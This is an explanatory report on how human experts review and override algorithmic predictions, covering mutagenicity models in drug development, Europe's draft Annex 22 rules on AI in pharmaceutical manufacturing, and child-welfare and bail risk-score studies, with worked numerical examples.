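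Expert review can also raise negative predictivity while lowering overall accuracy. Suppose a toxicologist at the first company examines the 700 impurities that the model cleared and reclassifies 100 as suspect, of which 30 are mutagenic. Negative predictivity rises to 95%, because only 30 of the remaining 600 are mutagenic. Overall accuracy falls, because she corrected 30 wrong classifications but changed 70 that were right.

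Her overrides are still worthwhile if missing a mutagenic impurity is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm over a harmless one. That is easy to accept when a false alarm leads to a laboratory test and a missed mutagen ends up in patients' medicine. It is riskier for the toxicologist to clear an impurity that a model has flagged, as in the earlier example, because patients may be exposed to a mutagen if she is wrong.

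*Is expert review an essential step when assessing mutagenic potential*, a paper from the software maker Lhasa Limited, addresses whether experts are still necessary as the models improve. Even if the models were much better, their average accuracy would be a poor guide when two of them conflict, since at least one must be wrong. A company with few toxicologists could reasonably have them spend most of their time on conflicts and unclear results.

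### What a reviewer needs to record

A note that reads "non-mutagenic, based on expert judgement" would give a regulator nothing to check. In the example, the toxicologist would need to identify the four chemicals she discounted, the nitro group that explains their results, and the seven negative tests with their sources. She should also list the other possible reactions she considered. Another toxicologist could then disagree with a particular step.

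The record also needs the name and version of each model. Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues report in *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* that developers typically release new versions every year, while a drug spends six or seven years in development. By the time the company applies for approval, the current version of the model may no longer make the prediction that the toxicologist overruled.

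A new version of the model could affect her decision in two ways. If the developers add her seven negative chemicals to the training data, it may predict that the impurity is not mutagenic, making her override unnecessary. If they add a mutagenic chemical that has the fragment but no nitro group, her argument fails, even though the model still gives the prediction she rejected. A later reviewer can recognise the second problem only if the record contains her reasoning, not just her conclusion.

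Written reasons don't prevent mistakes, whether they come from toxicologists or from demand planners justifying their forecast changes. But a toxicologist's reasons usually refer to chemical structures and test results that someone else can examine before any patient takes the drug.

### Human review in Europe's draft rules on AI

Companies that make medicines must follow *good manufacturing practice* (GMP), rules meant to keep every batch safe and consistent. In July 2025, PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, published a draft of *Annex 22*, which would add guidance on AI. The draft applies to critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

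Under the draft, companies could use a model for critical work only if it were *static*, meaning that it does not keep learning in use, and *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The draft therefore excludes generative AI and large language models from critical work. For less important work, it would allow them if a qualified person took responsibility for checking that the output was suitable.

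A person would not always need to check the output of an approved type of model. The main provisions on human review apply when a model informs an operator's decision and the company has tested the model less thoroughly than it otherwise would. The company should then describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any manual job, and keep records. For some critical processes, it might have to review or test every output.

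The draft does not give the operator an explicit right to override an output, nor does it require her to record a reason when she rejects one. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) says that a mode that lets people reject or modify the output is essential for compliance, and recommends logging every override.

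A more promising provision is that companies should consider having the model label a case "undecided" when its confidence is very low. Suppose a model inspects 1,000 vials. It is confident in 900 of its answers, of which 891 are right, and unsure of the other 100, of which only 60 are right. The inspector rejects half of the model's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones.

| | Model confident | Model unsure |
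|---|---|---|
| Vials | 900 | 100 |
| Model right | 891 | 60 |
| Errors corrected by the inspector | 4 or 5 | 20 |
| Right answers spoiled by the inspector | 89 | 6 |

Because the inspector makes results worse in the first group and better in the second, she would be more useful if she received only the uncertain vials, provided that the model's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. The draft would have companies log confidence scores during testing, so a data specialist could check this before anyone relied on the label.

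### The roles of process experts and data scientists

PIC/S would give domain experts more explicit authority than data specialists. An expert in the manufacturing process would be responsible for describing the model's purpose and inputs, including rare variations, and for the performance standard it must meet. That standard must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, so a company would have to measure how well its people do the job before it could show that the software met the standard.

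Data scientists appear only in a list of staff who should cooperate throughout the model's life, but the rules on testing would directly affect their work. People who develop or train a model should never have had access to its test data. In a company too small to keep these jobs separate, anyone who might have seen the test data could work on training only alongside a colleague who had not.

Explanations would mainly help the company decide whether to approve the model. During testing, the software should record which features led to each classification, for example with SHAP values or heatmaps, and someone should check that those features are relevant. In the Siemens experiment, by contrast, inspectors used a heatmap to judge each circuit board. Such a review also depends on who carries it out, as the data scientists who accepted scrambled explanation charts showed.

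*Engineering Data Architectures for AI/ML Integration in Regulated Manufacturing* (Shubina, Ranti and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who would have to make arrangements like these work. They came from six organisations that make medicines or medical devices and operate in Finland and internationally. Six were data architects (who design a company's data systems), six were AI specialists, and eight worked in compliance, validation or quality assurance. The interviews recorded opinions and ended just before the draft appeared.

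The few quotations with job titles suggest that the groups had different concerns. One data architect complained that documents were scattered across systems because of old organisational structures. An AI professional thought developers still rarely built the requirements of the EU's AI Act into their work. Another participant, whose job is not given, said that machine learning might give very good results that people could not understand.

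Shubina and colleagues pooled the answers of all three groups, so these quotations can't establish how common each concern was within a profession. Some participants thought regulation slowed AI down, while others thought it encouraged companies to digitise. The results don't show whether AI specialists or compliance staff were more likely to hold either view.

The study provides no evidence about overrides either. Most of the companies' AI projects were small trials, and using AI in critical manufacturing was not yet a priority. The researchers also did not select process engineers or factory operators as a group, although the draft would require companies to monitor operators' performance.

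### Legal status in late 2026

Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The public consultation closed in October 2025 with about 1,300 comments. In February 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) said it expected a final document by the end of the year.

If adopted, the annex would join the guidance that helps companies interpret GMP requirements, while the binding duties would still come from EU legislation (IntuitionLabs, 2026). Until the new annex takes effect, companies have to follow the existing Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in general, according to the software company Scilife.

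Regulators may not keep the exclusion of generative AI. ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, asked them to allow generative and continuously learning models in critical work if companies could justify the models through rigorous evaluation. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations* reports that many other respondents wanted rules based on risk instead of a ban on particular technologies.

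EMA held a workshop in June and July 2026. Its programme, *Good manufacturing practice*, asked experts how much human oversight companies would still need if they added *guardrails* (automatic controls that block or flag bad output) to an AI model, and whether that oversight would be sufficient. It also asked whether some critical decisions would remain unsuitable for AI under any combination of guardrails and oversight. Regulators were therefore still unsure how far a human reviewer could make up for an unpredictable model.

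The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken a broader position. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications and procedures. The FDA wrote that an authorised person in the company's quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) points out that the letter does not specify how much review is enough, or whether a tool with proven reliability would need less.

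The acting head of the FDA's drug centre used "over-reliance" to mean treating AI as a substitute for expert judgement. A manager who approved a correct specification without reading it would be over-relying on AI by that definition, but not by the one researchers use. The official's definition suits an inspector, who can ask for proof that someone reviewed a document, though a signature doesn't show that the reviewer would have noticed a mistake.

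### Whether the required review catches errors

In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose reviewers approved many plausible mistakes by an AI tool. The company had built the tool to classify *deviations*, departures from its manufacturing procedures, by risk, and its quality team approved every classification. During a later review, the company discovered that the tool had rated all the deviations from one site as medium or low risk, although some should have been rated high.

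The developers had trained the tool on data from a factory that made sterile products, but the site it misjudged did packaging. When the tool didn't find familiar words such as "sterile", it rated the deviation lower. Each rating looked reasonable on its own, so the reviewers could see the problem only by comparing several months of results.

Suppose 10% of deviations at a typical site are high risk. Ten in a row without a high rating would happen by chance about 35% of the time, but forty in a row would happen only about 1.5% of the time. A data specialist who looked at the totals could have become suspicious without knowing anything about packaging, and a process expert could then have worked out which ratings were wrong.

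Provisions in the draft annex might have caught this error. Under them, companies should consider subgroups, such as different sites, when they test a model, and monitor whether new inputs still resemble those for which they approved it. Bhandari doesn't say how many mistakes there were, and one consultant's story can't show how common they are, but it illustrates why reviewing each output separately may not be enough.

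Companies could also monitor how often reviewers change the AI's output, as *The Role of Humans in the AI Age* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2026) suggests. It warns that a low rate may mean either that the model is good or that people are approving its errors. The table compares two invented reviewers who each change 20 of 1,000 outputs, always correctly.

| | Accurate model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
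| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 20 |
| Errors approved | 0 | 80 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors expected in a recheck of 200 approved outputs | 0 | About 16 |

The override rate is identical, but a second expert who rechecked a random sample of approved outputs would quickly find the difference. She would have to work without seeing the AI's answer, or she might accept the same plausible mistakes. A company could also plant known errors, as researchers did in the experiments with doctors. Either check would fit the draft's instruction to monitor an operator's performance, but the draft doesn't specify either one.

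### How medicines regulators use AI themselves

Medicines regulators also have to decide how far to trust AI in their own work. IEU Monitoring's *Harnessing AI in medicines regulation* reports that in 2024 EMA and the heads of Europe's national medicines agencies issued principles for staff who use large language models. Pink Sheet's *EU Regulators Should Use AI Only When ‘Safe And Responsible,’ Says EMA* describes the principles as an attempt to benefit from these models while using them safely. The principles are guidance for staff and don't measure how many errors staff catch.

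Language models could help monitor the side effects of approved drugs. EMA (2026) reports that a group under its drug-safety committee is exploring this use with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which collects reports of suspected side effects from around the world.

Reviewers would find omissions especially hard to notice in such work. If a model summarised a patient's report and left out a serious reaction, the summary might still read well, and the reviewer would have to check the original to find the mistake. Suppose the model did this in 5 of every 1,000 reports. An agency that reread 200 originals would have about a 37% chance of finding no omissions, and would have to reread about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

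## Child-welfare screeners and judges who override risk scores

Child-welfare screeners and bail judges can't test a risk score before they act on it, because it predicts events that haven't happened yet. A toxicologist who doubts a computer's prediction about an impurity, by contrast, can ask for a laboratory test. What screeners and judges decide also affects whether anyone finds out if the prediction was right. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court.

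Researchers have still been able to judge overrides in both settings by studying officials' real decisions and, where they could, what happened afterwards. All the officials were domain experts, and no study had data specialists make the same decisions.

### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

At the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports need an investigation. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses county records to predict whether the child-welfare agency will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again, then displays the highest score for any child in the case. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", but a screener can decline it with a supervisor's approval.

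After the launch, a technical fault made the software read some records as zero, so it displayed some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether screeners would follow a wrong score. They studied 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate.

The researchers recalculated each score and compared families who had the same displayed score but different recalculated ones. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners ordered investigations for almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. A screener who relied only on the display would have treated the two groups alike. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those that should not have had the label.

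Screeners could override mistaken scores because they had heard the call, which the score did not take into account. They could also open the county's records, which were still correct, and see a parent's earlier welfare cases even if the software had counted them as zero. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

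Screeners could disagree with the displayed score without suspecting a fault, because they could rely on the call and the file whenever these suggested a different decision. Ignoring the tool completely would have produced the same pattern, but the screeners did not do that. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

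The study therefore provides good evidence that the screeners used the score without following it blindly. It is weaker evidence that their overrides protected children, because a "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the model would have produced with correct inputs. Even with correct inputs, the model could have been wrong about the child. Some records had also changed since the call, such as who the county believed had harmed the child, so a recalculated score might include information the screener didn't have. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault.

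Later decisions provide some evidence. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. But nobody could check the families whom screeners had decided not to investigate in the same way.

A data specialist could have found the fault by comparing the model's inputs with the county's records. The screeners compensated for the fault in many cases without discovering it, so the software kept displaying wrong scores.

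### Racial disparities with and without the screeners

In 2022 another team used Allegheny's data to ask whether screeners made the tool's racial disparities better or worse. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats that work with corrected data from the county. The table gives the share of children the county investigated, or would have investigated if it had followed the tool automatically. The last row comes from the study's counts of children at each risk level.

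| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating all high-risk cases | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only "mandatory" cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Stapleton and colleagues compare the second and third rows and conclude that screeners reduced the tool's disparities. The tool alone would have investigated more children of both races, which can widen a gap, but the last row suggests that this doesn't fully explain the difference. The tool's gap would still have been larger than the screeners' if it had investigated far fewer children than they did.

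The gap in the screeners' decisions hardly changed after they began using the tool. Their overrides kept the tool from widening the gap but did not reduce it. The figures are also not enough to tell whether the screeners' gap was fairer than the one the tool alone would have produced, because that depends on how many children in each group needed an investigation.

The corrected data reversed another result. The tool alone was more accurate than the screeners who used it in the original analysis (51.0% to 46.5%), but the screeners were more accurate in the new one (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which was better. An investigation can itself lead the agency to remove a child, so deciding to investigate can help make the tool's prediction come true.

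### An experiment with access to a score

Grimon and Mills (2025, last revised February 2026), in *Better Together?*, avoided that problem by measuring harm with hospital records, which cover children whether or not the agency investigates them. Their field experiment tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county. They randomly chose the families whose scores child-welfare teams could see. The experiment included 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022.

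Teams of about five people reviewed each report and had to agree whether to investigate. The score estimated the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. It was based mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not take the new allegation into account. Teams could ignore the score, but their notes show they looked at it in at least 73% of cases.

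| Result | Effect of access to the score |
|---|---|
| Share of reports investigated | No clear change from about 30% |
| Combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Down 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046) |
| Hospital admissions for injuries | Down 21%, from 0.17 to 0.13 per child (*p* = 0.068) |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | Down 60% (*p* = 0.004) |

The effect on the index is promising but not conclusive. Grimon and Mills had specified the index's six components in advance but not how they would combine them, and they had not planned the test on the worst 1%. The result for injuries is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The tool's developer also leads the wider research programme that includes the study.

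Surprisingly, teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they saw the score. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. When teams had seen the score, the children they decided not to investigate had less hospital-recorded harm afterwards, and investigators more often found injuries among the children they visited. Both results suggest investigations shifted towards children in greater danger.

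One possible explanation is that the score may have saved teams the work of piecing together a long family history, leaving them more attention for what had changed. When teams had the score, their notes were more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior" that relate the allegation to the family's past. Almost all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those in which the team had written that something was unclear. The explanation remains tentative because each kind of mention increased by only about four percentage points.

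Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts of their discussions that caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores but disregarded those in between. When they disagreed with a score, they seldom changed their decision to match it, and they said that it put too much weight on the past and lacked context. This criticism would have been accurate in Colorado, but caseworkers could also use it to excuse any override.

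The Colorado results on race are much less certain. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk far more often than other children at similar risk. When teams had the score, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. But the trial included only about 170 Black children. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant reduction in differences in harm between social groups. Grimon and Mills later traced that result to a software error, and the corrected reductions could be due to chance.

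### Why bail decisions hide some of their outcomes

After an arrest, an American bail judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release him on a promise to return, set conditions such as regular check-ins, require bail money, or detain him. In the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the law directs judges to release most defendants while limiting *pretrial misconduct* (missing a court date or getting arrested again).

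An algorithm scores both risks from 1 to 6, using factors such as age and criminal record. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases. Judges can disagree for any reason. Across 37,855 cases, they released 54% of the people the algorithm recommended detaining and overrode 12% of its recommendations to release.

When a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, the defendant can't miss court or commit a crime outside jail, so his clean record doesn't show whether releasing him would have been safe. Counting only released defendants would leave out the cases needed to evaluate this kind of override. If the researchers had assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, their estimate of the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

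They narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigns defendants to judges almost at random within a shift. Judges therefore see similar defendants, and a lenient judge's cases can show what would have happened to people whom a strict judge detained. An invented example shows how this works for defendants with low risk scores:

| Judge | Low-score defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
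|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10.0% |
| B | 90% | 11.0% |
| C | 95% | 11.5% |
| Line through the three judges, extended | 100% | 12.0% |

If these low-score defendants make up 85% of all cases, an algorithm that released exactly this group would have a misconduct rate of about 12%. A fourth judge who also releases 85% of her defendants but has a misconduct rate of 14% has chosen worse than the algorithm. The researchers repeated the calculation for different score cutoffs to compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Otherwise, a judge might look skilled just because she detained more people.

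The method depends on extending the line correctly. The researchers could check this because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, which left little to extrapolate. They also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed that all the remaining defendants would have committed misconduct, the worst case for the algorithm. Even under that assumption, 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

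### Most judges did worse, and a few did better

In the main analysis, 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the abstract of the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the margin of error is wide, roughly 41% to 97%. About 15.9% of the people whom judges released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those detained would have committed misconduct if released, so judges may have been jailing people who were safer than average. But the 9% is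 very uncertain, because a small error in the 14.7% estimate would change it a lot. Releasing everyone would also have increased the number of people who committed misconduct from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, even though the rate among those released would have fallen.

Judges' performance in the earlier half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the later half, after the researchers adjusted for statistical noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck. Better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience and politics. The only difference in background was that better judges were less likely to be former police officers.

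To test whether judges' additional information helped, the researchers built a model that imitated each group's release decisions using only the facts available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the additional information they used was probably valuable. The weaker judges would have made better decisions if they had applied their usual rules consistently, as their model did.

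Several other results fit this explanation:

- Weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state, and too little to warnings from court staff.
- They were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about a different defendant who had committed a serious violent offence while on release. This did not reduce misconduct.
- In a survey about setting money bail, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while better judges emphasised mental health, drug use and financial resources.

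The "high-skill" judges in these comparisons are a broader group than the 10% who beat the algorithm. The researchers could not estimate every judge's performance precisely, so they labeled judges "high-skill" if the probability that they did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. A judge with an 80% probability of doing worse would still qualify. The comparisons can help identify habits that go with better decisions, but a court could not use them to choose which judges to exempt from following the algorithm.

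Judges may also follow or reject advice for reasons unrelated to information. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges soon returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct hardly changed. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) explains that judges' decisions changed even when the risk predictions did not. A recommendation may make a lenient decision less risky for a judge, who can point to it if the defendant commits a crime.

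### What the screeners and judges knew

The allegation was the best information screeners had that neither child-welfare tool used. It was new and concerned the specific child. Screeners in Allegheny also had correct records when the software did not. Bail judges had much less to add. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes, and much of the report repeated what the algorithm already used. The rest, including the defendant's housing situation and staff warnings, helped only judges who could tell which details mattered.

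The screeners seem to have used their information more consistently, at least as a group. In Allegheny, their decisions matched the recalculated scores better than the displayed ones. In Colorado, a team had to agree, so a colleague could object if one person was reacting to a recent tragedy, whereas a bail judge decided alone. Teams may have an advantage here, but the trial did not compare them with individuals making the same decisions.

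The evidence does not establish that screeners are better than judges at overriding scores, because the studies made different comparisons. The Allegheny study compared screeners with a corrected score, the Colorado trial compared teams with and without a score, and the bail study compared judges with an algorithm working alone. Grimon and Mills could only estimate how their algorithm would have done by itself, because the law did not allow them to test it that way. The child-welfare studies also report averages, which could hide a minority of excellent or very bad screeners. The bail study could detect such differences between judges because each had at least 100 cases.

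### When the score has a different goal

An official can accept a prediction and still have good reason to override the recommendation. A child-welfare score may correctly give a high chance of foster care, but the screener has to decide whether an investigation would help. In this invented example, she has time to investigate only one of two children:

| | Risk of serious harm without an investigation | Risk with an investigation | Reduction (percentage points) |
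|---|---|---|---|
| Child A, whom a caseworker already visits | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| Child B, whose situation has just changed | 15% | 5% | 10 |

A score that predicts harm can rank one child above another even when investigating the second child would do more good. The Colorado results are consistent with this kind of reasoning. Many high-scoring children already had an open case, and in the previous year the agency had investigated 30% of those with the highest score. The teams also had legal limits. They had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history, and they could not justify investigating a family with a long history if the new report did not describe abuse or neglect.

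Stapleton and colleagues similarly object to measuring Allegheny's screeners by the tool's predictions, comparing it to scoring players at "a game they are not actually playing". The outcomes the tool predicts were not the ones the screeners thought mattered. An override that looks like an error by that measure may therefore be a correct decision about immediate safety.

The objection is weaker for bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there limits judges to considering the risk of misconduct. Judges might still care more about violence than about missed court dates, or try to reduce racial disparities, so the researchers tested several such goals. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities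 in release, so the less accurate judges were not generally giving up accuracy for fairness.

These tests can't cover every goal. A new arrest is an imperfect measure of a new crime, since it depends partly on where the police look. A judge who discounts the score for that reason objects to using arrests as the outcome, so arrest data can't prove her wrong. But an official could defend almost any bad override by citing a goal that nobody measures. An agency that wants to allow such overrides should have officials name their goal each time, then measure it separately, as the Colorado researchers did with hospital records.
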